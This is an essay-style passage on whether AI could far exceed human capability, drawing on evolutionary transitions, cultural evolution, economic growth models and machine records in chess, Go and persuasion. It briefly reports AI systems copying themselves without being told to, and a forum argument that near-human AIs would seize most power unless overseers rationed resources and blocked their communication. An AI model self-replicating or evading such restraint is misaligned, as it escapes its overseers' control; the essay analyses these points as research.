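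Szathmáry now thinks that another transition is possible without such a merger. In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry consider AI systems that copy themselves with variations and compete for computing power. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people choose which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where the environment selects them. In *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, stresses that such systems need not be intelligent to be dangerous. The rabies virus, for example, evolved to manipulate the behaviour of mammals without having a brain.

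The philosopher Maarten Boudry accepts that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat but thinks it is further off than has been claimed. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, but concede that this copying is "not yet a consequence of evolution". Selection requires differences between copies, so the experiments show only one of the ingredients that evolution needs.

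### Miles's argument that culture ended the rise of intelligence

James Miles, who writes on evolutionary theory, argues that natural selection can never produce a mind above the human level, on Earth or anywhere else. His essay *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* (2024) starts from the size of animal groups. Wildebeest can graze in herds of tens of thousands because eating grass takes no teamwork. Animals that depend on cooperation live in smaller groups, and cleverer animals are better at cheating, which makes large groups harder to hold together. Chimpanzees rarely live in groups of more than a hundred. Advanced language, writing and scholarship need far larger groups, so ordinary primate evolution stops well short of them.

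Miles argues that humans escaped this ceiling when their brains became complex enough for shared concepts, which allowed culture to hold together thousands of unrelated people. But once culture rather than biology determined how groups formed and behaved, natural selection had nothing left to act on, and intelligence stopped rising. Miles concludes that any other species that made the same escape would stop at the same point, so extraterrestrials may have better technology than ours but will have an average IQ of about 100.

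The argument is weak where it claims that selection stops. Natural selection needs only inherited differences that affect how many children people have, and culture doesn't remove those differences. Culture can even create new selection pressures. After some peoples began keeping cattle, genes that let adults digest milk spread among them within several thousand years. Selection also still acts on genes related to learning. Augustine Kong and colleagues (2017) found that, among more than 100,000 Icelanders, people with more of the genetic variants associated with longer education tended to have fewer children.

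The Icelandic result partly supports Miles's conclusion but contradicts his reason for it, because selection was still operating in that population and was making these variants less common. Years of education are also only a rough proxy for intelligence, and one country in the twentieth century is a small sample of human history. Intelligence would tend to rise in a culture where the most intelligent people had the largest families. Miles's conclusion holds only if no culture on any inhabited planet ever follows that pattern.

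Miles also has to assume that every species acquires culture at about the same level of intelligence. But a species without hands, such as dolphins, could become cleverer than people before it had any technology, and Miles gives no reason why language would have to arrive at a particular level of intelligence either. He infers that high intelligence is a one-in-a-billion event from the fact that one species in more than a billion has it. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) explains why a single case can mislead. A trait may look unique because the other lineages that had it died out, and an easy step may have come late because the environment was unsuitable until then.

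None of this matters much for AI, because Miles restricts his ceiling to minds that evolve naturally. Engineers can make machines more intelligent without relying on the more intelligent ones to reproduce more. Miles treats artificial general intelligence as a possible danger because he fears that a process resembling evolution would produce intelligence without compassion. His argument therefore concerns whether natural selection will produce minds that surpass ours, and even if it were sound, it would not affect the other two claims.

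### Deutsch's argument that people are already universal

The physicist David Deutsch offers an argument that does apply to machines. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he calls people "universal explainers", meaning they can understand anything that anyone can understand. He draws on the theory of computation, which holds that any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. No class of ordinary computer is more powerful. Deutsch thinks the human ability to create explanations crossed a similar threshold. People can break a long argument into steps and write down whatever they can't remember, so no explanation is beyond them in principle.

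If so, an AI could be a person, but it could not surpass people the way people surpass chimpanzees. It could only think faster and remember more. Deutsch adds that people could use the same technology to improve their own speed and memory, so the gap would not be permanent.

Nobody can check Deutsch's claim that people are universal explainers, because nobody knows how to write the program that makes them so. Even if he is right, the history of computers shows how much can still change after universality. ENIAC, a general-purpose electronic computer completed in 1945, could do about 5,000 additions a second, while one modern AI chip can do about 10^15 simple operations. Both can in principle run the same weather model. But when meteorologists first used ENIAC to forecast the weather in 1950, a 24-hour forecast took about 24 hours to compute, too long to be ready before the weather arrived.

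The human lifespan sets a similar limit. A person who performed one operation a second with pencil and paper would need about 30 million years to reproduce one second of the modern chip's work, so she would never see the answer even if she understood every operation. Memory matters too, because finding an argument is harder than checking it. Someone who can hold only a few ideas in mind at once might be able to check each line of a proof but never notice the connection that suggested it.

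In 1976, for example, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Their proof required a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases. Deutsch could fairly say that people supplied the explanation and the machine did the routine checking. But the theorem could be proved in practice only once that checking was fast enough, and a machine that also supplied the explanations would not have to wait for people.

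Speed and numbers could even be enough to pass the 2010 test for artificial superintelligence. Suppose a machine is no cleverer than one of the experts in the test, but its owners can run as many copies as there are experts, each thinking a hundred times as fast. If the copies coordinate as well as people do and don't have to wait for slow experiments, they will do the group's ten years of work in about five weeks, without understanding anything that people couldn't. Deutsch's argument is therefore compatible with capability rising a very long way. That would remain true if people could be given the same hardware, although it would affect who had the capability.

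### From eight events to a ninth

One could still try to use the dates of the earlier transitions to estimate when the next will occur. Eight transitions in about four billion years is one every 500 million years on average. If they occurred at random at that rate, the chance of another in any given century would be about one in five million.

The later transitions came closer together, so it may be wrong to assume a constant rate. Eukaryotic cells are roughly 1.8 billion years old, animals 600 million and insect colonies 150 million. Language is so recent that its exact age doesn't affect the estimate. The gaps between these transitions are about 1,200, 450 and 150 million years, each roughly a third of the one before. If that pattern continued, the next transition would come in about 50 million years.

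Agüera y Arcas's longer list implies a much higher chance of another transition, about one in 40 per century, because farming, cities and industry all appeared within the last 12,000 years, an average of one every 4,000 years. These three entries raise the estimate more than a hundred thousandfold, and they are among the hardest to reconcile with the biological criteria. People also remember recent changes in more detail than ancient ones, so a list that includes recent changes will tend to show acceleration even if there was none.

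Language coming last on the list is no evidence that the series is over, because only a species with language can write such a list, and the list can't include transitions that haven't happened yet. Szathmáry leaves the list open, describing some smaller changes, such as the cultures of other animals, as transitions that have "remained in bud" and might develop further over billions of years.

The dates of past evolutionary transitions are the wrong kind of evidence about AI, because natural selection didn't design its chips or training methods. Past transitions show that a new way of handling information can open up possibilities that the previous one would never have reached, which counts against any claim that human intelligence must be final. They don't show how large the next step would be. The relevant arguments for that concern mechanisms, such as exact copying, greater speed and a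 system's ability to redesign itself, and their strength doesn't depend on how many major transitions there have been.

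## From foraging bands to modern civilisation

People have added to their knowledge for thousands of years while their brains have stayed almost the same. History is therefore the nearest thing we have to an experiment on what accumulated knowledge can do, and its result is a common reason for thinking that capability can rise far above today's human level. In steps, the argument runs:

1. Human brains have changed little since everyone lived by foraging, about 12,000 years ago.
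2. What people can get done has grown enormously since then.
3. The growth must have come mainly from accumulated knowledge, tools and organisation.
4. What people can do today is therefore no more a natural maximum than what they could do 12,000 years ago.
5. Minds that accumulate knowledge faster than people do could go as far again.

The evidence for the first step is good. Some researchers have measured a fall of about 10% in average brain volume since the last ice age and others find no change, but neither result is consistent with a large increase. Children of foraging peoples who grow up in industrial societies also learn to read, drive and write software, and one generation is too short for genetic change to explain this.

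The last step of the argument is the weakest, because a large rise in the past doesn't guarantee another of the same size. European maps of the world came to cover far more land between 1450 and 1800, but then explorers ran out of new continents to find. We could run out of useful knowledge to discover in the same way.

### How large the gap is

The size of the gap depends heavily on what one measures.

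| Measure | Foragers | Recent figure | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Life expectancy at birth | About 30 years | About 73 years | 2.4 |
| Energy use per person | 5,000 kilocalories a day | 50,000 kilocalories a day | 10 |
| Travel speed | 5 km/h on foot | 900 km/h by airliner | 180 |
| World population | 4 million | 8 billion | 2,000 |
| World output (1990 dollars) | $0.4 billion a year | $41,000 billion in 2000 | 100,000 |
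| Arithmetic | 1 operation a second | 10^15 a second on one AI chip | 10^15 |

The early population figure comes from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978), and the figure for foragers' energy use is an estimate from Earl Cook's 1971 article in *Scientific American*. The modern energy figure is the world's annual use, about 600 exajoules according to the Energy Institute, divided by its population. Cook estimated that the average American at the time used 230,000 kilocalories a day, and using that figure instead would raise the ratio from 10 to 46. The ratio is below one for some tasks, such as tracking an animal on foot, at which most people today would be much worse than a forager.

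The economist Brad DeLong compiled the output figures by combining population estimates with guesses at early income. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* calls those early income estimates crude but finds the overall series plausible. On DeLong's figures, the world had about 1,600 times as many people in 2000 as in 10,000 BC, and output per person was about 70 times as high. Population therefore doubled more than ten times, while output per person doubled only about six times.

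"As far again" could therefore mean a lifespan of 175 years or another factor of 10^15 in arithmetic. These ratios show that capability can rise a long way without any change in the brain, at least when capability includes tools and the number of people using them. None of the ratios measures intelligence.

### The collective brain

In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran short of food at Cooper Creek in central Australia, where the Yandruwandha people had lived for generations. The explorers began eating nardoo, a fern that the Yandruwandha ate, but they seem to have skipped part of the preparation, which neutralises a substance in the fern that destroys vitamin B1. Both men died with plenty of nardoo to eat, while their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

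The anthropologist Joseph Henrich tells this story in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). Burke and Wills had the same kind of brains as the Yandruwandha but lacked knowledge that the Yandruwandha had built up over many lifetimes. Probably nobody ever worked out the whole procedure, and the people who followed it didn't need to know why it worked. Henrich calls a population whose members learn from one another in this way a collective brain. Its power depends on how many people belong to it, how well they are connected and how accurately they copy one another. It produces cumulative culture, which is knowledge and technique that build up beyond what one person could invent.

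On this reading, the gap between foragers and modern people is weak evidence of how far individual intelligence can go. The philosopher Magnus Vinding (2017), in *Response to a Conversation on “Intelligence”*, argues that the brain played only a modest part in humanity's rise. DeLong goes further in *Anthology Intelligence*, arguing that humanity's collective brain is already a superintelligence.

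The forum post *How Smart Are Humans?* bases a forecast about AI on this reading. It supposes that people are only about 1.5 times as intelligent as other primates, and that complex language accounts for most of the remaining difference in what they achieve. If so, orangutans with language might eventually outcompete people without it. A species can acquire language only once, so AI would not get a second gain of that kind. AI progress would produce geniuses but nothing incomprehensibly beyond them.

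In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also attribute human power to knowledge and tools. They point out that modern people, who can alter the planet's climate, would already count as superintelligent compared with people without technology. They see AI as another tool, so they expect it to add to human power, and they doubt that it will far outperform trained people at tasks such as forecasting and persuasion.

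These writers accept that capability has risen a long way, but they disagree with the original argument about what an AI would need to repeat the rise. A better mind would be enough if the rise came mostly from individual intelligence, but if it came mostly from culture, the AI would need other minds to learn from and time to try things out.

### Evidence from apes and toddlers

Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) compared 105 two-and-a-half-year-old children with 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tests concerned the physical world, such as following a hidden reward as it moved, judging quantities and using a stick to reach something. Others were social. In one, the experimenter showed how to get a reward out of a tube and then let the child or ape try.

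| | Physical tests | Social tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | 36% |
| Orangutans | 59% | 33% |

The children led only on the social tests, as Henrich's account predicts. He argues that human children are unusually good at learning from others, and that the rest of their advantage comes later, from what they learn. If people were simply cleverer all round, the children should have led on both kinds of test.

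The comparison may exaggerate the social difference. Frans de Waal and other primatologists objected that the children had a parent beside them and were tested by a member of their own species, while the apes faced a human through a barrier. The physical tests are also limited because a toddler's brain is still developing. An adult's lead over a chimpanzee in physical reasoning might come from teaching or from brain development after the age of two and a half, and the study doesn't separate the two.

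Children who grew up without culture would be better evidence, but there are few cases. Genie, an American girl, was kept isolated by her family until she was 13. A year later, her estimated mental age was between five and eight. She had also suffered severe abuse, so nobody can tell how much of her difficulty came from her lack of language.

### The Tasmanian case

Henrich's best-known evidence comes from Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago, and about 4,000 people lived there when Europeans arrived. They had one of the simplest toolkits on record, with about two dozen kinds of tool. Their ancestors had made bone tools, and had eaten scaly fish until nearly 4,000 years ago. Henrich (2004) argued that the population had become too small to keep its more difficult skills.

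In his model, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most copies are worse than the original by about α, but they vary, and β measures how widely. A lucky learner sometimes surpasses the original, and this happens more often when there are more learners. Average skill changes in each generation by

change = −α + β(0.577 + ln N),

where N is the number of learners. Skill declines when N is smaller than

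N* = e^(α/β − 0.577).

The ratio α/β expresses how hard the skill is to copy. A skill with a ratio of 4 survives in a band of 31 people. A ratio of 9 requires about 4,500 people, slightly more than Tasmania had, and a ratio of 12 requires about 91,000. These values are only illustrative because nobody has measured α or β for Tasmanian tools.

Critics doubt that population size was the cause. The anthropologist Dwight Read (2006) argued that the complexity of foragers' tools is more closely related to their environment than to their numbers. Others suggest that the Tasmanians lost only skills that were no longer useful, because they needed fewer sewn clothes, and so fewer bone tools, in a warmer climate, and because seals and shellfish gave them more food for their effort than fish. Krist Vaesen and colleagues (2016) reviewed the wider archaeological record and found no good support for population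 size as an explanation of cultural change, though Henrich and others dispute their reading.

Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010) compared ten Pacific island societies and found support for Henrich. Larger populations had more kinds of fishing tool, and more complex ones. Malekula, with 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, and Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. The sample is small, and Hawaii is an outlier. Hawaii also had 250 times as many people as Malekula but little more than five times as many kinds of tool. Henrich's formula likewise rises slowly with population, because N enters it only as a logarithm.

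The general case for the collective brain is therefore good, although the evidence from Tasmania is uncertain. Nobody in the dispute thinks one person alone could reinvent even a simple toolkit, so the argument that knowledge accumulates across minds holds whichever side is right. The two sides disagree about how much capability another million minds would add.

### Chollet's argument and Yudkowsky's reply

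François Chollet, who created the Keras neural network library, used the collective brain to argue against runaway AI progress in "The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion" (2017). A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read and might have known a language of fewer than 5,000 words. Today's most gifted people have far better surroundings, but they still don't solve problems in proportion to their test scores. Chollet concludes that the environment limits what a brain can do. He argues that civilisation as a whole will build superhuman AI, and that no single AI will be able to build a better one alone, just as no single person can.

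Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticises Chollet's essay almost line by line. It mainly tests whether Chollet's reasoning would also show that people can't be much more capable than chimpanzees. Chimpanzees depend on their environment too, and even the cleverest doesn't build rockets, but we can't infer from this what people can do.

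The test works well against the argument from gifted people. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than average, so his career can't show what such a brain would achieve. The test works less well against the argument from culture, because Chollet can reply that people surpass chimpanzees because they have culture, and the tests on apes and toddlers give him some support.

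Yudkowsky's other main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that Google DeepMind trained without any record of human games. Human players had built up knowledge of Go over many centuries, and no individual could have recreated it. AlphaGo Zero surpassed it after three days of playing against itself. This shows that, in at least one domain, a single system can go beyond what a civilisation has learned.

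Go is an unusually favourable case, however. AlphaGo Zero was able to play nearly five million games in those three days because a computer can simulate Go perfectly with very little computation. It accumulated experience much faster than people do, but it also needed far more than any person gets. Chollet's claim could still hold wherever the experience has to come from the physical world. A researcher testing whether a drug is safe, for example, has to wait for patients to take it.

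Yudkowsky also cites a 1999 game that Garry Kasparov won against thousands of people, who chose their moves together on the internet with advice from four strong players. The game suggests that people combine their thinking badly, probably because they have to do it through speech and writing. It is weaker evidence that a single mind doesn't need culture, because Kasparov had grown up studying other people's games.

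The two also disagree about whether brains slow research down. Chollet thinks brains have never been a significant bottleneck in the design of AI. Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times as fast, with no faster experiments except those they can do on their computers. He guesses that progress would be about 50 times as fast, which is still a very large gain after losing 95% of the speedup to other bottlenecks. He has no data for this number, but for Chollet to be right, other bottlenecks would have to cancel nearly all of the speedup.

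### What exact copying adds

Genewein and colleagues expect AI culture to evolve much faster than human culture, because AI systems can copy what they have learned instead of teaching it slowly. Identical systems can also share the changes that learning makes to their internal settings, which people cannot do. A thousand copies can each work on a different task and compute how their settings should change, and then every copy receives the average of the changes, so each one learns from all thousand tasks.

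In Henrich's model, copying AI systems exactly would remove α, the typical loss of skill from one generation to the next, so no population would be too small to keep a skill. It would also remove the lucky errors that drive improvement in the model, so any advance would have to come from the systems' own work. A million identical copies might also keep having the same ideas, whereas Henrich's collective brain depends on people who know different things.

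Shared experience has a further limit. Genewein and colleagues note that a system cannot always learn how to act by watching another system act. A recording of a good doctor shows that she gave a patient a certain drug, but it may not show the symptom that made her choose it. A system that imitates the recording could learn to prescribe the drug in the wrong cases. Copying the doctor's whole mind would avoid this, but that is possible only if the doctor is a machine.

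The possibility of copying weakens the scenario in *How Smart Are Humans?*. One commenter there argues that if people owe their advantage to transmitting knowledge, AI should gain an even larger one, since it can transmit knowledge far better. Language may then have been the first in a series of similar steps after all. Another commenter asks how a god would differ from a genius who runs at 10,000 times human speed on 10,000 processors.

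*How Smart Are Humans?* defends the scenario but accepts most of this. Even AIs of roughly human intelligence would end up with most of the power on Earth if nobody restrained them. But their growth would depend on memory, data and processing time, which people could ration, and an overseer could stop the copies from communicating freely. The paper's argument is therefore more about how people could control the AIs' rise than about whether capability would stop near human level.

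### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted a model to 54 estimates of world output over the last two million years, most of them DeLong's. In his preferred version, history consists of three growth modes, each with its own steady doubling time.

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Doublings of output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
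| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | More than 9.2 |

Hanson combines an old mode that produces x with a new one that produces y using the formula

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a).

If a is 1, the two add up. A larger value makes the change more sudden, and a value near zero makes it very gradual. The best fit gives 2.4 for the arrival of farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour. For industry it gives 0.094, because better farming released workers for factories and factories improved farming.

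Farming doubled output about 246 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 144 times as fast as farming. The industrial doubling time of 6.3 years is about 2,300 days, so repeating the past ratios gives

2,300 / 246 ≈ 9 days and 2,300 / 144 ≈ 16 days.

An economy that doubled every 16 days would grow more than seven millionfold in a year. Hanson concedes that it is hard to see how this could happen, but argues that a forecast of industrial growth would have sounded just as fantastic to a farmer. He expects growth this fast to reach physical limits within a few decades at most.

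Two ratios are too few to show how much such ratios vary. Hanson adds a third by comparing growth in the hunting era with the earlier growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years. This ratio agrees well with the other two and implies a doubling time of about two weeks for the next growth mode. But brain size isn't economic output, and a different measure of evolutionary progress would have given a different ratio.

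The forecast depends even more on the choice of model. Hanson also tried adding up four exponential modes, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. This version fits the data almost as well as his preferred one, with an average error of 1.8% rather than 1.7%. The ratios between its successive doubling times imply that the next doubling time could be anything from 18 days to four years. When Hanson fitted both versions only to data up to 1900, the four-mode version predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the next century and the preferred version predicted 22-fold, while actual growth was 37-fold.

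No one has observed a world economy that doubles every 6.3 years. The model treats industry as still taking over, and in the year when the old and new modes contribute equally, the economy grows at the average of their growth rates. For 2020, this implies a doubling time of about 12.5 years. In the decade before the pandemic, output grew by 3 to 3.5% a year, a doubling time of 20 years or more. If we replace 6.3 years with 23 and recalculate both ratios, the next doubling time is between five weeks and seven months.

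Growth has slowed since the steep rise in the model's data. According to *Hyperbolic growth*, the doubling that ended in 1960 took 20 years, the next took 15, and the one after that took 20. Open Philanthropy reports that output per person in the richest countries has risen by about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up. Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* argues that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, and that nobody can be sure whether this one will.

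The economist David Roodman makes a more basic objection: adding up exponentials has little theory behind it. He says that, taken literally, it means the seeds of every economic revolution already existed two million years ago. Hanson suggests that a mode may become possible only when the economy reaches a certain size or density, but this doesn't explain why each mode should be over a hundred times faster than the last. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson claims only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a mode with a doubling time measured in days.

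### Kremer's population model

The economist Michael Kremer offered a mechanism in 1993. Each person has some small chance of inventing something, and everyone can use the invention, so technology improves faster when there are more people. Better technology feeds more people, and for most of history the population grew until most of them were living near subsistence again. Population therefore kept pace with technology, and its growth rate was proportional to its size:

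growth rate = k × P, or dP/dt = kP²,

where P is the population and k is a constant. Under this rule each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If one takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500, then 250, and infinitely many doublings fit into 2,000 years. The population would become infinite on a definite date.

In Kremer's full model, people who become rich enough have fewer children, which breaks the link between technology and population. The world's population growth rate peaked above 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1%.

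Kremer also compared regions that the rising seas had separated at the end of the ice age. By 1500, the connected lands of Europe, Asia and Africa had the most advanced technology, followed in order by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, while the inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island had died out. This order matches the size of the regions, as his theory requires, but it also matches differences in climate and in the animals and plants that people could domesticate. Five regions are too few to tell these explanations apart.

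In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel examined the data behind the claim that growth has steadily accelerated and found very little support for it. Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC appear to come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Growth certainly sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but Garfinkel thinks this could have been a single transition rather than part of a long trend. Archaeological estimates, which he considers better grounded, are weak evidence against steady acceleration. He also thinks Kremer's model probably overstates how much invention contributed to early growth.

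The AI researcher Paul Christiano agrees that the early numbers are poor. An error of a factor of 1.5 in the population estimate for AD 1 would be enough to erase the apparent acceleration between then and 1500. But removing bad data doesn't settle the question in Garfinkel's favour. Christiano prefers a model of continuous acceleration because it needs fewer adjustable numbers than three separate exponentials, and because growth clearly did accelerate for several centuries after 1500, when the data are better.

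In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman argues that Garfinkel tested too narrow a claim, that the growth rate is exactly proportional to the size of the economy. Roodman lets the growth rate rise in proportion to output to the power B, so that B = 0 gives ordinary exponential growth and B = 1 gives Kremer's rule. He estimates that B has been about 0.55 since 10,000 BC. Each doubling then takes about 68% as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings would still fit into a finite time. But the economy of 1820 was somewhat larger than his model would have predicted from data up to 1700, and he accepts that growth may have come in separate bursts, which may all be over.

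Nobody counted early populations, and reanalysis can't recover the missing data, so evidence from early history is unlikely to show which of these models is right. Kremer's mechanism can still be judged separately from his data. It stopped working once extra wealth no longer led to extra people. AI could restore that link, because a company that earns more can buy more chips and run more copies of its systems. How much growth this would cause depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and on how many of them need experiments that extra copies can't speed up.

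## How far machines have passed people so far

Machines have already overtaken the best people at some skills, so in a few cases we can measure what happens after human level. Board games offer the clearest measurements because they have fixed rules, ranked players and records going back to the 1950s. Persuasion and forecasting are closer to ordinary work, and AI has only recently matched or passed skilled people at them.

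### Draughts, chess and Go

The first draughts program ran in 1951. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) suggests that programs reached beginner level by about 1956, when the computer scientist Arthur Samuel demonstrated one on television. The program Chinook lost a match to the world champion Marion Tinsley in 1992, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Checkers Solved* (2007). In a 1994 rematch, they drew six games before Tinsley withdrew because of pancreatic cancer. Chinook took the title without having beaten him in a full match.

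In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and his team proved that draughts ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake. *Checkers Is Solved* (2007) reports that the game has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions and that dozens of computers had worked on the proof almost continuously since 1989. No program can do better than a draw against a perfect opponent, but AI Impacts points out that programs could still get better at beating imperfect ones. If two moves are equally safe, one may be much more likely to lead a person into a mistake, and the proof doesn't show which.

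In 1957, chess programs played at about beginner level, with an Elo rating of around 800. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but one short match doesn't show which player was stronger overall. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) therefore dates the point when programs passed the best humans to 2006, when the Swedish Chess Computer Association rated the program Rybka at 2902. Kasparov's highest rating was 2851, and the human record is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, from 2014. By July 2020, the best program on the Swedish list had reached 3558. On another list, kept by the engine testing group CCRL, Stockfish was rated about 3640 in 2025, when Carlsen's rating was about 2840.

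A lead of 800 points would mean odds of 100 to 1, but that figure shouldn't be taken literally, because ratings only compare players within one pool. If a chess federation added 500 points to every member's rating, its predictions about their games would stay the same. People and programs earn their ratings in separate pools, and few serious games now connect the two. If the programs' ratings are 100 points too high relative to the human ones, every program's lead over Carlsen is 100 points too large.

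The measured progress of programs since 2006 is more reliable because the ratings come from one list. The best program of 2020 is rated 656 points above Rybka, so it should score about 44 points in every 45 games against it. Some of that gain came from faster computers. In their first 14 years above human level, programs gained nearly a third of the 2,082 points that cover the whole human range, from an 800-rated beginner to Carlsen at his peak.

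Machines took longer to pass the best human players at Go. The first program dates from 1968, and programs were better than human beginners by 1987. In May 2017, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player. That October, a new version won 89 of 100 games against the May version, a gain of about 360 Elo points in five months. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) uses this result to settle when programs passed the best humans. Even if the May version had been lucky and would normally have won only one game in nine against Ke, the October version would have been his equal.

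A program can be far ahead in ordinary play and still have a serious weakness. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for flaws in KataGo, a Go program stronger than any professional, and found that KataGo misjudges groups of stones that form a ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned to exploit this and won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo without computer help during play. KataGo's rating did not reflect the weakness because a rating summarises results against the usual opponents, who had never tried to exploit it.

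### How long it took to cross the human range

| Skill | From | To | Years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | Beginner | Better than the best person | About 49 |
| Draughts | Beginner | About equal to the best person | 33 to 38 |
| Go | Beginner | Better than the best person | More than 30 |
| StarCraft, a video game | Beginner | High professional | About 20 |
| Recognising objects in photographs | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 |

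These figures, which AI Impacts (2020) collected, count against a popular argument that AI should cross the human range almost at once, because the difference between a dull person and a genius is tiny compared with the difference between a mouse and a person. The blog post *Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse* describes how its author found this convincing until he saw records showing that chess and Go programs took decades to get from the level of the worst human players to that of the best.

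AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* considers whether general AI would cross the human range equally slowly. If general ability is a bundle of narrow skills, and each skill crosses the range gradually and at its own time, general ability should cross gradually too. But faster hardware may have driven most of the progress in chess and Go, while better algorithms or more training data could drive progress in general AI. The number of years a crossing takes also depends on how many people work on the problem and how much money they have, and computer Go had very few people and very little money for most of its history.

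So a long crossing doesn't mean that the human range is wide in any absolute sense. But chess programs passed through human level without any obvious change of pace, which makes it less likely that human level is a special point where machines speed up or stop. The evidence from Go is less clear, because programs improved fairly gradually until AlphaGo, a large leap that happened to carry them past the best human players.

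### Whether chess ratings show a limit to intelligence

The novelist Hugh Howey, however, argues in *Is Intelligence Asymptotic?* that after chess programs passed people, they slowed down near a rating somewhere over 3,500 instead of "zooming into the stratosphere". He thinks the best human players face a similar barrier at around 3,000, and concludes that AI in general will probably hit a limit like ours, at some multiple of our level.

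The Swedish ratings show no slowdown up to 2020. Programs gained about 43 points a year from 1957 to 2006 and about 47 a year from 2006 to 2020. The early ratings are unreliable, since AI Impacts could not find a clear source for them. The last gain, from 3529 in 2019 to 3558 in July 2020, is smaller than average, but the period is too short to show a trend. The 2025 CCRL figure can't extend the series because it comes from a different rating pool.

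Suppose that ratings have flattened since then, or soon will. Draws could cause this even if programs kept getting better at chess. Most experts believe that perfect play in chess leads to a draw, as in draughts, although nobody has proved it. Imagine a program that plays 100 games against a perfect opponent, draws 98 and loses two. The perfect player scores 0.51 per game, and its lead in Elo points is

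400 × log₁₀(0.51 / 0.49) ≈ 7.

If the program lost ten games and drew 90 against a perfect player, the perfect player's lead would still be only 35 rating points. A perfect player could understand chess far more deeply than this program and have almost no way to show it. Organisers of computer tournaments already make programs start from lopsided positions, because too many games would otherwise end in draws. A perfect player's apparent strength therefore depends on its opponents and the starting positions, and AI Impacts knows of no particular upper bound.

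Human skill can change too. Bilalić (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, reports that elite human play changed twice, in the late 1990s with personal computers and the internet, and in the late 2010s as chess programs based on neural networks spread. Carlsen has called one of these programs, AlphaZero, his hero. People may get closer to a stronger machine by studying its games, so the gap depends partly on what they learn from it.

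Howey's larger mistake is to treat a limit on the game as a limit on the player. Even a mind a million times as capable as Schaeffer's computers could only draw against perfect play in draughts. But a battery designer can try to make a battery that holds more charge, costs less or lasts longer, and if physics rules out further gains in one of these, the designer can work on the others or on something else. Open-ended work may have limits too, but the record of a closed game doesn't show where they are. Howey is right, though, that the speed at which machines passed us doesn't show that they will keep improving forever.

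### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect AI to surpass people at many real-world skills by as much as it has at chess. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that many outcomes depend so heavily on chance that trained people already perform about as well as anyone could. For example, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest or at forecasting geopolitical events, especially if the forecasters work in teams with simple tools.

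The best evidence on persuasion comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four experiments in which 6,923 participants had nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes with a persuader, then rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted about something non-political, and the researchers measured every shift in opinion relative to that group.

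| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the proposals on which they expected to be most persuasive and spent an average of eight paid hours on research, and the best performers won up to £1,000. The researchers then invited them back for coaching, and 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their past conversations. Measured within each experiment, the AI's lead over them fell from 6.0 to 4.1 points, but chance could explain the debaters' own improvement. Across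 the first two experiments, nobody had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

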